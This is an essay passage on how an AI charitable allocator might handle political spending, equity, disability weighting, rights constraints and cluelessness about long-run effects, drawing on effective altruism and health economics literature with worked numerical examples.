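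An AI allocator that acts for many donors makes the problem more acute. Suppose 10,000 people who disagree about politics each give it $1,000 to help the poor. If they made their own political donations, some would cancel out and the rest would be spread across many causes. An allocator that applies one estimate to all the money would spend it as a single donor with $10 million and one opinion would. This would solve the coordination problem in Broi's game, since the allocator chooses for both players and can pick the better outcome. It would also concentrate political power in a system that no voter chose. An AI that can write 100,000 personal letters to legislators has a lot of political influence even before it spends any money.

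If the allocator avoids politics for these reasons, it faces the original complaint that it treats symptoms and leaves their causes alone.

### Limits on an AI's political activity

Lechterman suggests limits for human donors that an AI's owner could borrow. Donors can run a service as a temporary demonstration and, if local people like it, hand it over to the public authorities. They can pay for poor people to organise and speak for themselves, though foreign money can discredit a movement and local elites can capture it. Or they can enter politics only to counter someone else's undue influence, such as tobacco companies' marketing in poor countries. Tobacco is an easy case, but in most political fights each side thinks the other has undue influence, and an AI allocator shouldn't decide who is right.

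The strictest limit is to keep the AI out of politics altogether. This limit is easy to explain, fairly easy to enforce, and the safest default for a system with authority to spend. But if the campaign in the example really has a 3% chance, refusing it means giving up 4,000 averted deaths on average. Staying out also doesn't make the allocator politically neutral, as the loss of government health workers in Ugandan villages shows.

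An AI that only informs donors leaves the decision to people who can argue with each other and answer for what they support. But it can still influence them. A chatbot that tells 100,000 donors that a campaign has a 3% chance of success could move as much money as a large foundation. It should also explain who opposes the reform and why, and what the campaign would need to achieve to be more cost-effective than direct aid.

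The owner could also let the AI pay for a campaign when a person tells it to. The instruction has to name the campaign, since a donor who asked for the most good per dollar hasn't agreed to lobby anybody. Approval can become a formality if donors accept whatever the AI suggests, so they should choose the cause before they see the AI's ranking. The AI should also keep each donor's political money separate, which loses some of the benefit of coordination but preserves the donors' disagreements.

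Most AI allocators should probably inform donors about reform, fund particular campaigns only when a donor specifically instructs them to, and never spend on elections. The allocator's owner would still have to decide what counts as politics. The advisers GiveWell funds in health ministries change how governments spend public money, as a lobbying campaign might. But a ministry can dismiss its advisers, whereas it has no such power over a foreign donor who pays for a campaign against it.

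## Equality, priority to the worst off, and rights

An allocator that stays out of politics still decides who gets help. If it follows the rule of most benefit per dollar, it ignores how the benefits are spread. Gabriel sees three separate problems with this and illustrates each with an invented case. Such an allocator gives no weight to inequality in itself, passes over the worst-off people when they are expensive to help, and may accept grave harm to a few people to benefit many others.

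### Two villages

In the first case, two villages in different countries need help, and neither knows the other exists. A donor can fund a programme that splits its money equally between them and does substantial good, or one that spends everything in one village and does slightly more good. Since the villages never interact, inequality between them can't cause resentment or domination, so someone who cares about equality only for its effects has no reason to split the money. Many people would still split it, because they think it is unfair for place of birth to decide who gets everything.

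Suppose each village has 100 people who can expect 40 years of healthy life. The equal programme adds 5 years per person in both villages. The concentrated programme adds 10.2 years per person in one village and nothing in the other. The average is 45 years under the equal programme and 45.1 under the concentrated one, so a maximiser chooses the concentrated programme.

Economists can put a price on the inequality. They calculate an "equally distributed equivalent", the level of health that would be exactly as good, if everyone had it, as the actual unequal distribution. Asaria, Griffin and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes*, use a version that amounts to this:

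equivalent = (average of *h*^(1 − *ε*))^(1 ÷ (1 − *ε*))

Here *h* is each person's healthy years, and *ε* measures how much the decision maker dislikes inequality. At *ε* = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *ε* approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, which for the concentrated programme is √(50.2 × 40), or 44.8 years. The equal programme still scores 45, so it ranks higher. It ranks higher at any *ε* above about 0.35, because the two programmes' totals differ so little.

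A coin toss would give each village an equal chance of the larger benefit without lowering the total, though one village would still end up with nothing. An allocator designed to promote equality should also check what other donors are giving. If one village already has plenty of help, splitting the new money equally preserves the gap.

### Ultra-poverty and the priority view

In Gabriel's second case, a donor chooses between two programmes for people in extreme poverty. One targets literate men in cities and lifts many of them out of poverty permanently. The other works mainly with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, and has some success but raises overall welfare less. An allocator that maximises welfare would fund the first programme. Gabriel expects such choices to be common because the very poorest often have several problems at once, such as remoteness, chronic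 illness and few skills. Programmes that address all of these problems cost more. An allocator that makes the same choice every year will never reach the poorest people.

On the priority view, a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view as ranking outcomes by a sum:

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

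Each *w* is one person's lifetime wellbeing, and *g* is a function that increases with *w*, but more and more slowly. If *g* is the square root, raising someone's wellbeing from 4 to 5 increases *g* by 0.24, while raising someone else's from 16 to 17 increases it by only 0.12.

Giving priority to the worst off is different from valuing equality. If a fire destroys the richer village's clinic and helps nobody, the gap between the villages shrinks. An egalitarian has to call that an improvement in one respect, while someone who holds the priority view sees only a loss. But an allocator can often avoid choosing between these views, because for a fixed group of people, Asaria and colleagues' formula ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum that gives priority to the worst off.

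The priority view is easy to confuse with the diminishing value of income, which cost-effectiveness analysis already counts. In GiveWell's units, an extra $100 is worth 0.42 of a doubling of consumption to someone who lives on $300 a year and 0.22 to someone who lives on $600. The priority view applies after that adjustment. Even if two people gain the same amount of wellbeing, it gives more weight to the worse-off person's gain.

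A grant could give one unit of wellbeing each to 100 people who live near a road, or to 60 worse-off people in remote villages. The remote group takes priority only if each unit it receives counts more than 1.67 times as much (100 ÷ 60). The *ε* this requires depends on how much worse off the remote people are. Under the same formula, applied to wellbeing, a small gain to someone with half as much wellbeing counts 2^*ε* times as much, so any *ε* above 0.74 is enough. If the people near the road are only 20% better off, *ε* has to exceed 2.8.

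The ranking also depends on the unit used to measure benefits. Suppose each person received $100 instead, and people in the accessible group lived on $600 a year and those in the remote group on $300. Measured in doublings of income, the remote group would gain 24.9 in total and the accessible group 22.2, so the remote group would rank first without any extra weight. An analyst who measures benefits in dollars and adds a large bonus for poverty may therefore only be correcting for the diminishing value of income, without giving the worst off any priority.

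Helping the worst off can also be the more cost-effective choice. *Equity-Informative Economic Evaluations of Vaccines* reviews ten studies that calculated cost-effectiveness separately for different groups. They found that vaccination did more good per dollar among groups with more disease, especially poorer and rural ones. But the studies compared vaccinating people with not vaccinating them. Once a programme has covered the households that are easy to reach, the remaining ones may cost much more.

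### Measuring who gains and who loses

Richard Cookson, a health economist at the University of York, and colleagues developed distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, a way to measure these trade-offs in real programmes. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found 54 published studies in the field, most from after 2015.

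The analyst first estimates how many healthy years each social group can expect over a lifetime. The second step is to estimate the years each group gains from the programme, minus the years it loses because the money came out of other health services. The analyst then calculates the equally distributed equivalent for each option at several values of *ε* to find the value at which the ranking changes.

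Asaria and colleagues tried this on bowel cancer screening in England, where uptake was 61% in the least deprived areas and 35% in the most deprived. They compared a basic reminder letter for everyone, at £3.50 each, with a more personal letter, at £7 each, for the half of people who lived in deprived areas or in those with the most residents of South Asian origin. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Compared with no screening, the universal letter gained 42,642 QALYs per million people and the targeted letter gained 41,581, after subtracting the health that the same money could have produced elsewhere. The targeted letter was better only if *ε* was about 8 or higher.

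That result assumed that everyone loses equally when the health service pays for the letters. At *ε* = 7, sending no reminders is best if the least healthy group bears the whole loss, while the targeted letter is best if the healthiest group bears it. Nobody knew which group actually bore the loss. An AI allocator that reports only who receives a programme's benefits leaves out who bears the losses, which can change which option is best.

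Dawkins, Mirelman and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in low- and middle-income countries*, applied the method to vaccination in Ethiopia against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. They compared the existing programme with a hypothetical one that spends more on rural delivery. The extra spending would buy healthy years at $69 each. If the health system could otherwise buy them at $50, the rural version would leave the population with 7,395 fewer healthy years overall. It would still be the better choice for a decision maker with an *ε* above 5.66, which means counting health gains to the poorest fifth at least 3.86 times as much as gains to the richest.

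The $50 figure matters at least as much as the ethics. Dawkins and colleagues chose it partly because it made the trade-off visible, and the estimates they drew on run from $10 to $255. Below $27.95, the existing programme is better however much the decision maker dislikes inequality, and above $69.45, the rural one is better even for someone who doesn't care about inequality. Better evidence on what Ethiopia's health budget achieves elsewhere might therefore settle which programme is better without anyone having to agree on how much weight to give equality.

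### The disability objection

Dawkins and colleagues valued each death averted at the healthy life expectancy of the child's wealth group. Their weight of 3.86 implies that the richest fifth can expect about 27% more healthy years than the poorest. Before they applied that weight, saving a child from the poorest fifth therefore counted about a fifth less than saving one from the richest. They point out that measures like theirs can indirectly discriminate against people who are poor, old or disabled.

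According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, the philosopher Dan Brock traced concern about this problem for disabled people to two events. In 1990 the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibited discrimination on the basis of disability, and in 1992 Oregon proposed using cost-effectiveness and quality of life to ration services under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

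Suppose two 40-year-olds will each die without a $5,000 operation and live another 30 years with it. One has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.3. The operation yields 30 healthy years for the patient without the disability and 30 × 0.7 = 21 for the other, so an allocator that can afford only one operation always saves the patient without the disability. If the allocator has a fixed limit of, for example, $200 per healthy year, it refuses the disabled patient even when nobody else needs the money, because the operation costs $238 per healthy year for that patient and $167 for the other.

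If the weight of 0.3 exaggerates how much the disability lowers wellbeing, a better weight will shrink the problem. But some conditions do make life worse, and the objection is that this shouldn't lower a person's claim to be kept alive. Each of the usual repairs has a price:

| Repair | How the two patients compare | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Count every year of life as a full year | 30 each | Curing the disability counts for nothing |
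| Ignore disabilities that predate the treatment | 30 each | A third patient, whom the operation leaves with the same disability, still counts for 21 |
| Count lives saved | 1 each | Saving someone for a month counts as much as saving someone for 30 years |
| Draw lots | Equal chances | An average of 4.5 healthy years per choice |

The first repair also fails when a disability shortens life. Dawkins and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a simple count of deaths averted, but warn that this count can mislead about the overall health gain. Repeating the analysis seems sensible for an AI allocator too, because comparing the two results shows whether the quality adjustment changed the outcome.

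The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord defend the maximising approach by arguing that every alternative is worse. In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, they accept that it favours healthy patients over disabled ones when all else is equal. In *Rationing and rationality* (2013), they argue that any system of priorities has at least one of four unpalatable results: a preference for early death, pointless violations of autonomy, discrimination against disabled people, or circular preferences. They reject lotteries and rights-based systems because these lead to circular preferences.

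An allocator that refuses to discriminate by disability can end up with circular preferences. Ann has no disability and Ben has one, and the allocator can save Ann, save Ben, or save Ben and also cure his disability. Because it refuses to discriminate, it treats saving Ann and saving Ben as equally good. It also treats saving Ann and curing Ben as equally good, since either way one person survives in full health. But saving and curing Ben is better than only saving him. If saving Ben costs slightly less than saving Ann, and saving Ann costs slightly less than saving and curing Ben, the allocator prefers saving Ben to saving Ann, saving Ann to saving and curing Ben, and saving and curing Ben to only saving him.

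Davies (2019), in *Bursting bubbles?*, agrees that Beckstead and Ord have found a real problem but denies that the principle against discrimination causes it. An allocator could avoid this particular circle by first choosing the best treatment for Ben and then deciding whether Ann or Ben should get treatment. It would need to limit spending at the first step, or it might buy Ben a very expensive cure with money that could have saved someone else.

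The objection matters most for systems that rank individual people. A bed net campaign doesn't choose between disabled and non-disabled children, and GiveWell's weights for averting a death vary with age but not with disability. A model that ranks individual cases for treatment could routinely discriminate, even without a disability field in its data, if it predicts how many healthy years each person will gain.

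### Rights as limits

In Gabriel's third case, a country's sweatshops have lifted many people out of poverty, but fatal accidents have increased. Campaigners ask a donor to back a law that would make the factories safer but reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes most effective altruists would refuse, even if they had nothing else to spend the money on.

A cost-effectiveness calculation could easily count against a workplace safety law. Suppose the law would prevent 20 deaths a year but eliminate 10,000 jobs, each worth 0.2 of GiveWell's units to the worker. At 86 units per death, GiveWell's value for a 40-year-old, the law would gain 1,720 units and lose 2,000. Gabriel objects that people who have a right to safe working conditions shouldn't have to die for the sake of other people's incomes. He defines a right as a justified claim that resists this kind of adding up. The workers' agreement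 to take the jobs may not answer the objection, because people with no decent alternatives will accept very bad terms.

The case is complicated because the factory owners, not the donor, violate the workers' rights. A limit on the allocator's own conduct would stop it from investing in an unsafe factory, but wouldn't require it to pay for a campaign against one. For rights to require that, the allocator has to treat protecting them as a goal, an approach Gabriel attributes to the economist Amartya Sen. But goals can conflict, and then the allocator needs weights again. Some of the 10,000 people who lose their jobs might also object that they weren't consulted.

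In an encyclopedia entry on effective altruism, MacAskill and Pummer define it as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints". An allocator following this definition first removes every option that crosses one of these limits, then chooses the option that does the most good from those that remain. A removed option can't be chosen however high its total, though it could be if the allocator only subtracted points for crossing a limit.

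Limits of this sort can greatly reduce the good that aid does, or not reduce it at all. If a school health programme could treat 10,000 children without asking their parents, but only 8,000 parents return a consent form, then requiring consent means 2,000 fewer children are treated. A ban on discrimination loses no benefit where the best programme already serves everyone. A ban on any risk of serious harm would rule out a vaccine that prevents 1,000 deaths and causes one, so the owner has to say which harms the limit covers and how likely they must be.

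A guaranteed minimum is also a limit, and how many fewer deaths the allocator averts because of it depends heavily on how the owner words it. For example, an allocator has $10 million for three regions, and averting a death costs $4,000 in the North, $6,000 in the East and $20,000 in the West.

| Rule | Deaths averted in North | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
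| At least $1 million per region | 2,000 | 167 | 50 | 2,217 |
| At least 200 deaths averted per region | 1,200 | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |

Guaranteeing each region some money lowers the total by 283. Guaranteeing each region a result lowers it by 900, because the allocator has to keep paying the West's high price until the West reaches 200. A guaranteed result is closer to what people usually mean by a right, since funding that saves hardly anyone is of no real use to a region.

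Actual differences in cost-effectiveness between regions can be much smaller. Olsen, Norheim and Memirie (2021), in *Reducing regional health inequality*, modelled the expansion of pneumonia treatment for children in Ethiopia. Starting where treatment was most cost-effective, including the capital, Addis Ababa, cost $13,407 per death averted. Starting in the three regions with the highest child mortality cost $14,323. With the second plan's budget of $54.8 million, the first plan would avert about 4,100 deaths and the second about 260 fewer, a difference of 6%. The first plan slightly widened the gap in life expectancy between regions and the second narrowed it. Someone who gives a death averted in the worst-off regions just 7% more weight should choose the second. The model also assumed that untreated pneumonia is equally deadly everywhere. If it kills more children where malnutrition is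 worse, the difference between the plans could be even smaller.

### What defenders of the maximising rule reply

Halstead and colleagues don't think the objections change much in practice. They argue it is "reasonable to believe" that the Against Malaria Foundation does very well by the standards of equality, priority and sufficiency (the view that everyone should have enough). In the online discussion of their paper, a commenter called this weak because nobody had asked people who care most about equality to set out their values and then ranked charities by those values. One author replied that they had made only a modest claim because that was all the evidence supported. Another commenter pointed to researchers already working on fair priorities in health, including Ole Norheim, who later co-wrote the Ethiopian pneumonia study. But such studies compare programmes within a health system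 and don't test a list of recommended charities.

Beckstead made a similar point to Gabriel, that nets help some of the world's poorest people, give a normal lifespan to children who would have died, and violate nobody's rights. The priority view supports this more strongly than it may seem to, because if what matters is wellbeing over a whole lifetime, a child who dies at two is among the worst-off people anywhere, however rich the family. But this defends nets as a cause, and doesn't help an allocator choose between a village by the road and one two days' walk away.

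An effective altruist could also hold that equality, priority to the worst off, and rights do not matter in themselves, or that they bind governments but not private donors. Gabriel answers that this position assumes a moral theory that may be false, and drives away people who want to give effectively but also care about fairness.

Ignoring costs also wrongs people. In the regional example, guaranteeing 200 averted deaths everywhere means 400 more children survive in the East and West and 1,300 more die in the North. Parents in the North, who are probably poor too, could fairly ask why the allocator would pay five times as much to save a child in the West. A defender of the minimum can say that people in the West have a stronger claim because they have had less all their lives, but that claim would have to be about five times as strong. The parents' complaint carries much less force against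 Olsen and colleagues' 7%.

### Weights, floors, prohibitions and who sets them

Gabriel suggests some mild changes. Effective altruists could use equality and priority to break ties, check their recommendations for serious harms to individuals, and give different advice to people with different values. Gabriel concedes in a note that breaking ties wouldn't change the verdict in either of the first two cases. Tie-breaking might matter more in practice, depending on what counts as a tie. GiveWell's range for nets in Uganda was so wide that, if overlapping ranges count as ties, an allocator could pass over a programme rated at 18x for a fairer one rated at 10x. Advice tailored to the user's values suits a chatbot, but a system that spends a shared budget needs one set of rules.

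The designer has to decide whether to treat each concern as a weight, a floor or a prohibition. Weights suit concerns about how benefits are spread, because a large enough difference in cost can still outweigh them. A floor suits a basic service that everyone should have, provided someone first works out its price in each region. Prohibitions should be few and narrow, and cover things the owner would refuse to do however large the total benefit, such as treating people without their consent or ranking someone lower because of a disability. An allocator that applies its weights before checking the prohibitions may spend weeks developing a plan it can't use.

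Setting the value of the inequality-aversion parameter, *ε*, is harder than choosing the formula that uses it. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, surveyed 244 members of the public online and found a median *ε* of 10.95. At England's level of inequality, this value gives health gains to the poorest fifth six to seven times the weight of gains to the richest fifth. It is well above the 5.66 that would favour rural vaccination in Ethiopia, but Dawkins and colleagues stress that English views aren't directly relevant there and that the decision belongs to Ethiopian policymakers.

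A median can also hide deep disagreement. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a similar median weight of six to seven, but about 41% of respondents were strict egalitarians and about 33% gave answers the researchers classed as "pro-rich". Only 21% held an intermediate view like the one the median describes, compared with about half in Britain. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, also found stronger aversion when researchers described the inequality as between social classes than when they gave the groups neutral labels.

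England's health service hasn't adopted the survey's number. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises it on which treatments to fund. NICE accepts distributional analyses but forbids analysts to weight QALYs by social group, according to its *Support document* on health inequalities. Companies may submit evidence on who gains and who loses, and a committee decides whether it justifies a higher price. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) lists only two such cases in the first fourteen months. A committee accepted that a cervical cancer drug could reduce inequality, and found that a drug for biliary tract cancer would make a negligible difference.

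Authority over the numbers is also divided. NICE sets its own methods, but a UK government consultation document treats the cost-effectiveness threshold as a matter of public policy, while ministers may not dictate individual recommendations. Authority over an AI allocator could be divided similarly. A government that uses one for its own clinics should set the weights and floors through a process its citizens can challenge. A private donor can choose whether to favour the worst off, but has no authority to waive a recipient's right to refuse treatment. The company that builds the model has the weakest claim to set any of this, but its choices apply wherever the owner leaves a setting blank. A blank setting isn't neutral, because it usually means equal weights and no floor, and experiments suggest that language models' answers favour some distributions over others.

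## Unknown long-run effects of aid

An allocator can only weigh effects that somebody has traced, however much importance it gives to equality and rights, and most effects of saving a life come much later. The priest Max Tremmel said that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had, as a boy, saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) uses the story to show how a plainly good act can have terrible consequences that nobody could foresee.

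Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000) that a huge number of acts have vast and unforeseeable effects. Delaying a couple by a few seconds can change which child they conceive, and the effects of that child's life then spread through the rest of history. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 14* (2009) sets out the argument and describes the foreseeable consequences as "a drop in the ocean" by comparison. Lenman concludes that a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide anyone. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the problem extends to other theories, because any plausible morality gives consequences some weight.

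### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves argues that an act's effects spread because each changed birth leads to more changed births, contrary to some philosophers' hope that the effects fade. The good and bad effects also don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it will on average be about 800 units from zero. A helper can therefore rarely be much more than 50% sure that one act will turn out better than another.

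But a helper can choose sensibly without being sure of the results, usually by comparing expected values, which are averages of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose helping an elderly woman across the road does her 1 unit of good and also, through a chain of delays, either adds or removes a million units. Helping her could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. The possible gains and losses of a million units therefore average out to zero, and the expected value of helping her is still 1 unit. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

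This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman and many others reject the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. For example, the probability that a book drawn from a shelf is red could be one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle doesn't hold in every case. Medical statistics also relies on some form of it, and when one story is the exact mirror image of another, there is little doubt about how to divide the possibilities. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves thinks.

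### Nets, population and extinction

In a complex case, people have reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is bed nets.

Saving 100 children adds 100 people to the population at first, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. If they have 60 fewer in total, the population ends up 40 larger, and if they have 120 fewer, it ends up 20 smaller. Mogensen cites many studies in which lower fertility offsets the lives saved and others in which it offsets only some of them. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now will make the population smaller.

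Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife, but they also produce more inventions, and philosophers disagree about whether adding a happy life makes the world better in itself. Healthier children may speed up economic growth, though the evidence is mixed. Richer families tend to eat more meat, which increases the number of farmed animals. Using land to feed them displaces wild animals, whose lives may be good or bad. Greaves also raises Clough's worry that aid weakens political pressure for public services.

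These effects could matter far more than the direct benefit if they change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that at least 10 quadrillion lives are at stake. Changing the risk by one in 38 trillion would then matter as much as the 263 child deaths that $1 million of nets averts in Ituri. Nobody could detect such a small change or say whether nets raise or lower the risk. Not knowing the direction of an effect is a deeper problem than having a noisy estimate or a benefit that is hard to measure.

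### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen asks whether an impartial donor has to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. GiveWell then estimated that nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The argument has three steps:

1. With evidence this incomplete, a single probability overstates what anyone knows. A set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, represents a reasonable donor's beliefs better.
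2. The donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. Decision theorists call this the maximality rule.
3. Long-run effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value between the two charities. On at least one function in the set, these effects make nets worse than wishes.

It follows that the donor doesn't have to prefer nets. The donor doesn't have to prefer wishes either.

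Suppose nets do 10 units more direct good than wishes, and their indirect effects will turn out to be worth either −100 or +120. If *p* is the probability of the good result, the expected advantage of nets is:

10 + 120*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 220*p* − 90

If the evidence is compatible with any *p* from 0 to 1, this ranges from −90 to +130. If the evidence narrows *p* to between 0.3 and 0.6, it ranges from −24 to +42. In both cases the donor can't tell whether nets are better.

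This differs from a tie, which the smallest extra benefit would break. If the direct advantage of nets doubles to 20, the narrower range becomes −14 to +52, which still includes zero. Nets would be better under every function only if their direct advantage exceeded 34. A charity could therefore become twice as cost-effective by GiveWell's measures without changing the verdict.

Mogensen admits that nobody can prove a donor's probabilities should vary this widely, and relies on intuition for that step. Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but doesn't know of a decision theory that justifies them without understating the uncertainty.

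The maximality rule also has an odd result, because it can allow someone to miss a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse, so taking both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of the event could be anything from 10% to 80%, neither bet alone is better than no bet across the whole range, so the rule allows someone to refuse each in turn. An allocator that assesses grants one at a time could make the same mistake with two programmes whose risks offset each other, so it should also assess them together.

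Mogensen also considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it ranks first on at least one function. If nets do harm by increasing the population, funding family planning might be better than both nets and wishes. If there is such an alternative for every worry about nets, wishes never rank first and the rule excludes them. Mogensen doubts that a reliable alternative exists for every worry.

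### Insisting on one probability

The most direct reply is that a rational donor settles on one value of *p*, however unsure of it they feel, and compares expected values as usual. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, gives a version of this reply in which the donor's probability is fragile, meaning further evidence or thought could easily change it.

This approach has the advantage of showing how much research would be worth. At *p* = 45%, nets have an expected advantage of 9 units. If the donor could first find out which indirect effect will occur, they would fund nets only in the good case, and their expected gain would rise to 58.5 units. Finding out would therefore be worth 49.5 units, more than five times the expected advantage of nets.

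But at *p* = 40% the advantage of nets becomes −2, and no evidence about the next thousand years can distinguish 40% from 45%. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a forum post with the same title as Greaves's paper, objects that any such figure is arbitrary, not just hard to choose. Defenders of single probabilities answer that the donor has to choose something. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give the donor a reason to choose one option over the other.

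Greaves accepts that the defenders may be right. Decisions about going to war, having children or taking a job also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should also make decisions despite this uncertainty. DiGiovanni thinks the comparison fails because people understand everyday choices far better than the whole future. That is true of choosing a job, but it is less clear for going to war.

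### Acting on foreseeable effects

Charity evaluators mostly count only the effects they can foresee. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that reuses his title, argues that invisible high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Burch-Brown (2014) argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow them.

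These replies work well when the unknown effects are symmetrical, but leaving out the population effect of nets means setting it at zero, one value in a range from −34 to +32. A long record of good results could justify a pattern such as "save children's lives". The record over decades is encouraging, but nobody has one for the effects over many centuries, which matter most if Bostrom's figures are even roughly right.

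Giving later effects less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because some near effects are harder to judge than some distant ones. A helper who wants to ignore only the effects that nobody can judge needs a way to identify them.

### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose such a method. The helper identifies the beneficiaries for whom nobody can tell which option is better, sets them aside, and decides on the basis of everyone else. Their version of Mogensen's case has these values:

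| Donation | Child saved from malaria | Child granted a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | +50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | +50 |

The probability that resources run out is 30% if the donor funds wishes, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor funds nets. The expected value of wishes is 6, and that of nets is between −60 and +15. Because 6 falls within that range, the maximality rule permits either. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future people, which leaves nets with a value of 10 and wishes with a value of 1, so the donor funds nets.

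A simple version of bracketing, which sets people aside one at a time, can favour a programme that is certain to do less good. Suppose a storm will flood one of two villages, and nobody can put a probability on which. Programme A does 10 units of good in the flooded village and 1 unit in a third village far away. Programme B does 20 units of good in the village that stays dry and none elsewhere. Whichever village floods, B does 20 units in total and A does 11. But nobody can tell which programme is better for either of the two villages, so simple bracketing sets both aside and favours A because of the 1 unit it does in the third.

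Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. In the storm case, that group is all three villages, so the helper chooses B. In the donation case, it is the two children, so the helper still chooses nets.

Both versions can rank programme X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, because they set aside different people in each comparison. An allocator that makes a series of exchanges could end up with a slightly worse version of the programme it started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the helper plan the whole series in advance and discard any plan that is clearly worse even when no one is set aside.

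A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues suggest that small regions of space and time may work better than individual people, partly because today's acts affect who will exist. But the choice of regions can reverse the result. If a single region contained both the child saved from malaria and all the future people, nets would be worth between −60 and +15 in that region and wishes would be worth 5. Nobody could tell which was better for the region, so the allocator would set it aside, and the only beneficiary left would be the child who gets a wish. Small regions rule out this grouping, but any choice of size is still somewhat arbitrary. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the simple version, which treats each person as one beneficiary. This fits how most people think about aid, but it still has to deal with people whose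 existence depends on the choice.

Bracketing is the best available defence of what charity evaluators already do, though it rests on the common-sense intuition that effects nobody can judge shouldn't override a clear benefit. An allocator that uses it still has to count indirect effects that researchers have measured, such as the loss of government health workers in Ugandan villages.

### Keeping future choices open

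A helper could also save the money, or spend it on research, until somebody understands the long-run effects better. DiGiovanni thinks people should pursue such cautious options if they believe the options can be justified without arbitrary guesses. But money held back from nets could have prevented child deaths, which later donations can't reverse.

Whether waiting is better than acting now also depends on the same unknown probabilities. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of ever finding out which indirect effect nets have, and waiting halves the value of whatever the donor does afterwards. If *p* is 60%, acting now is worth 42 and waiting is worth about 23. If *p* is 30%, acting now is worth −24 and waiting is worth about 2. A donor who can't rule out either value of *p* can't say whether waiting is better, even before considering the unknown effects of waiting itself.

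Waiting makes most sense when an answer is likely to arrive soon. It might be reasonable to delay expanding the programme to wait for the results of a two-year study of how families respond to falling child mortality, but not to let children die now in the hope that somebody will eventually understand the next ten thousand years.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that the donor can list the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni argues that nobody can. Many outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people can picture others, such as "humanity settles other planets", only in outline. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness and builds an argument on three premises:

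1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a helper needs a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the helper's picture of the consequences is vague enough, no such reason exists for either act.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences of any act is that vague.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

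Suppose a donor knows that *p* is 45%, so that nets beat wishes by an expected 9 units across all the outcomes anyone has listed. The donor also assigns a 5% probability to outcomes nobody has conceived. If those outcomes favour wishes by more than 171 units on average, wishes have the higher expected value overall. Nobody can rule this out, because the effects could include changes to the whole human future. There is also no principled way to choose the 5%.

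DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown outcomes are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. On this argument, discovering one new outcome usually changes what people should expect of the rest, and there is no reason to think the possible discoveries balance exactly. In an earlier essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni proposes calculating an act's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the unknown outcomes, and suspending judgement when the results disagree.

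Donors who switch from bed nets to projects designed to protect the long-run future still face uncertainty about long-run effects. Kollin and colleagues cite the worry that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon, and that publicity about catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

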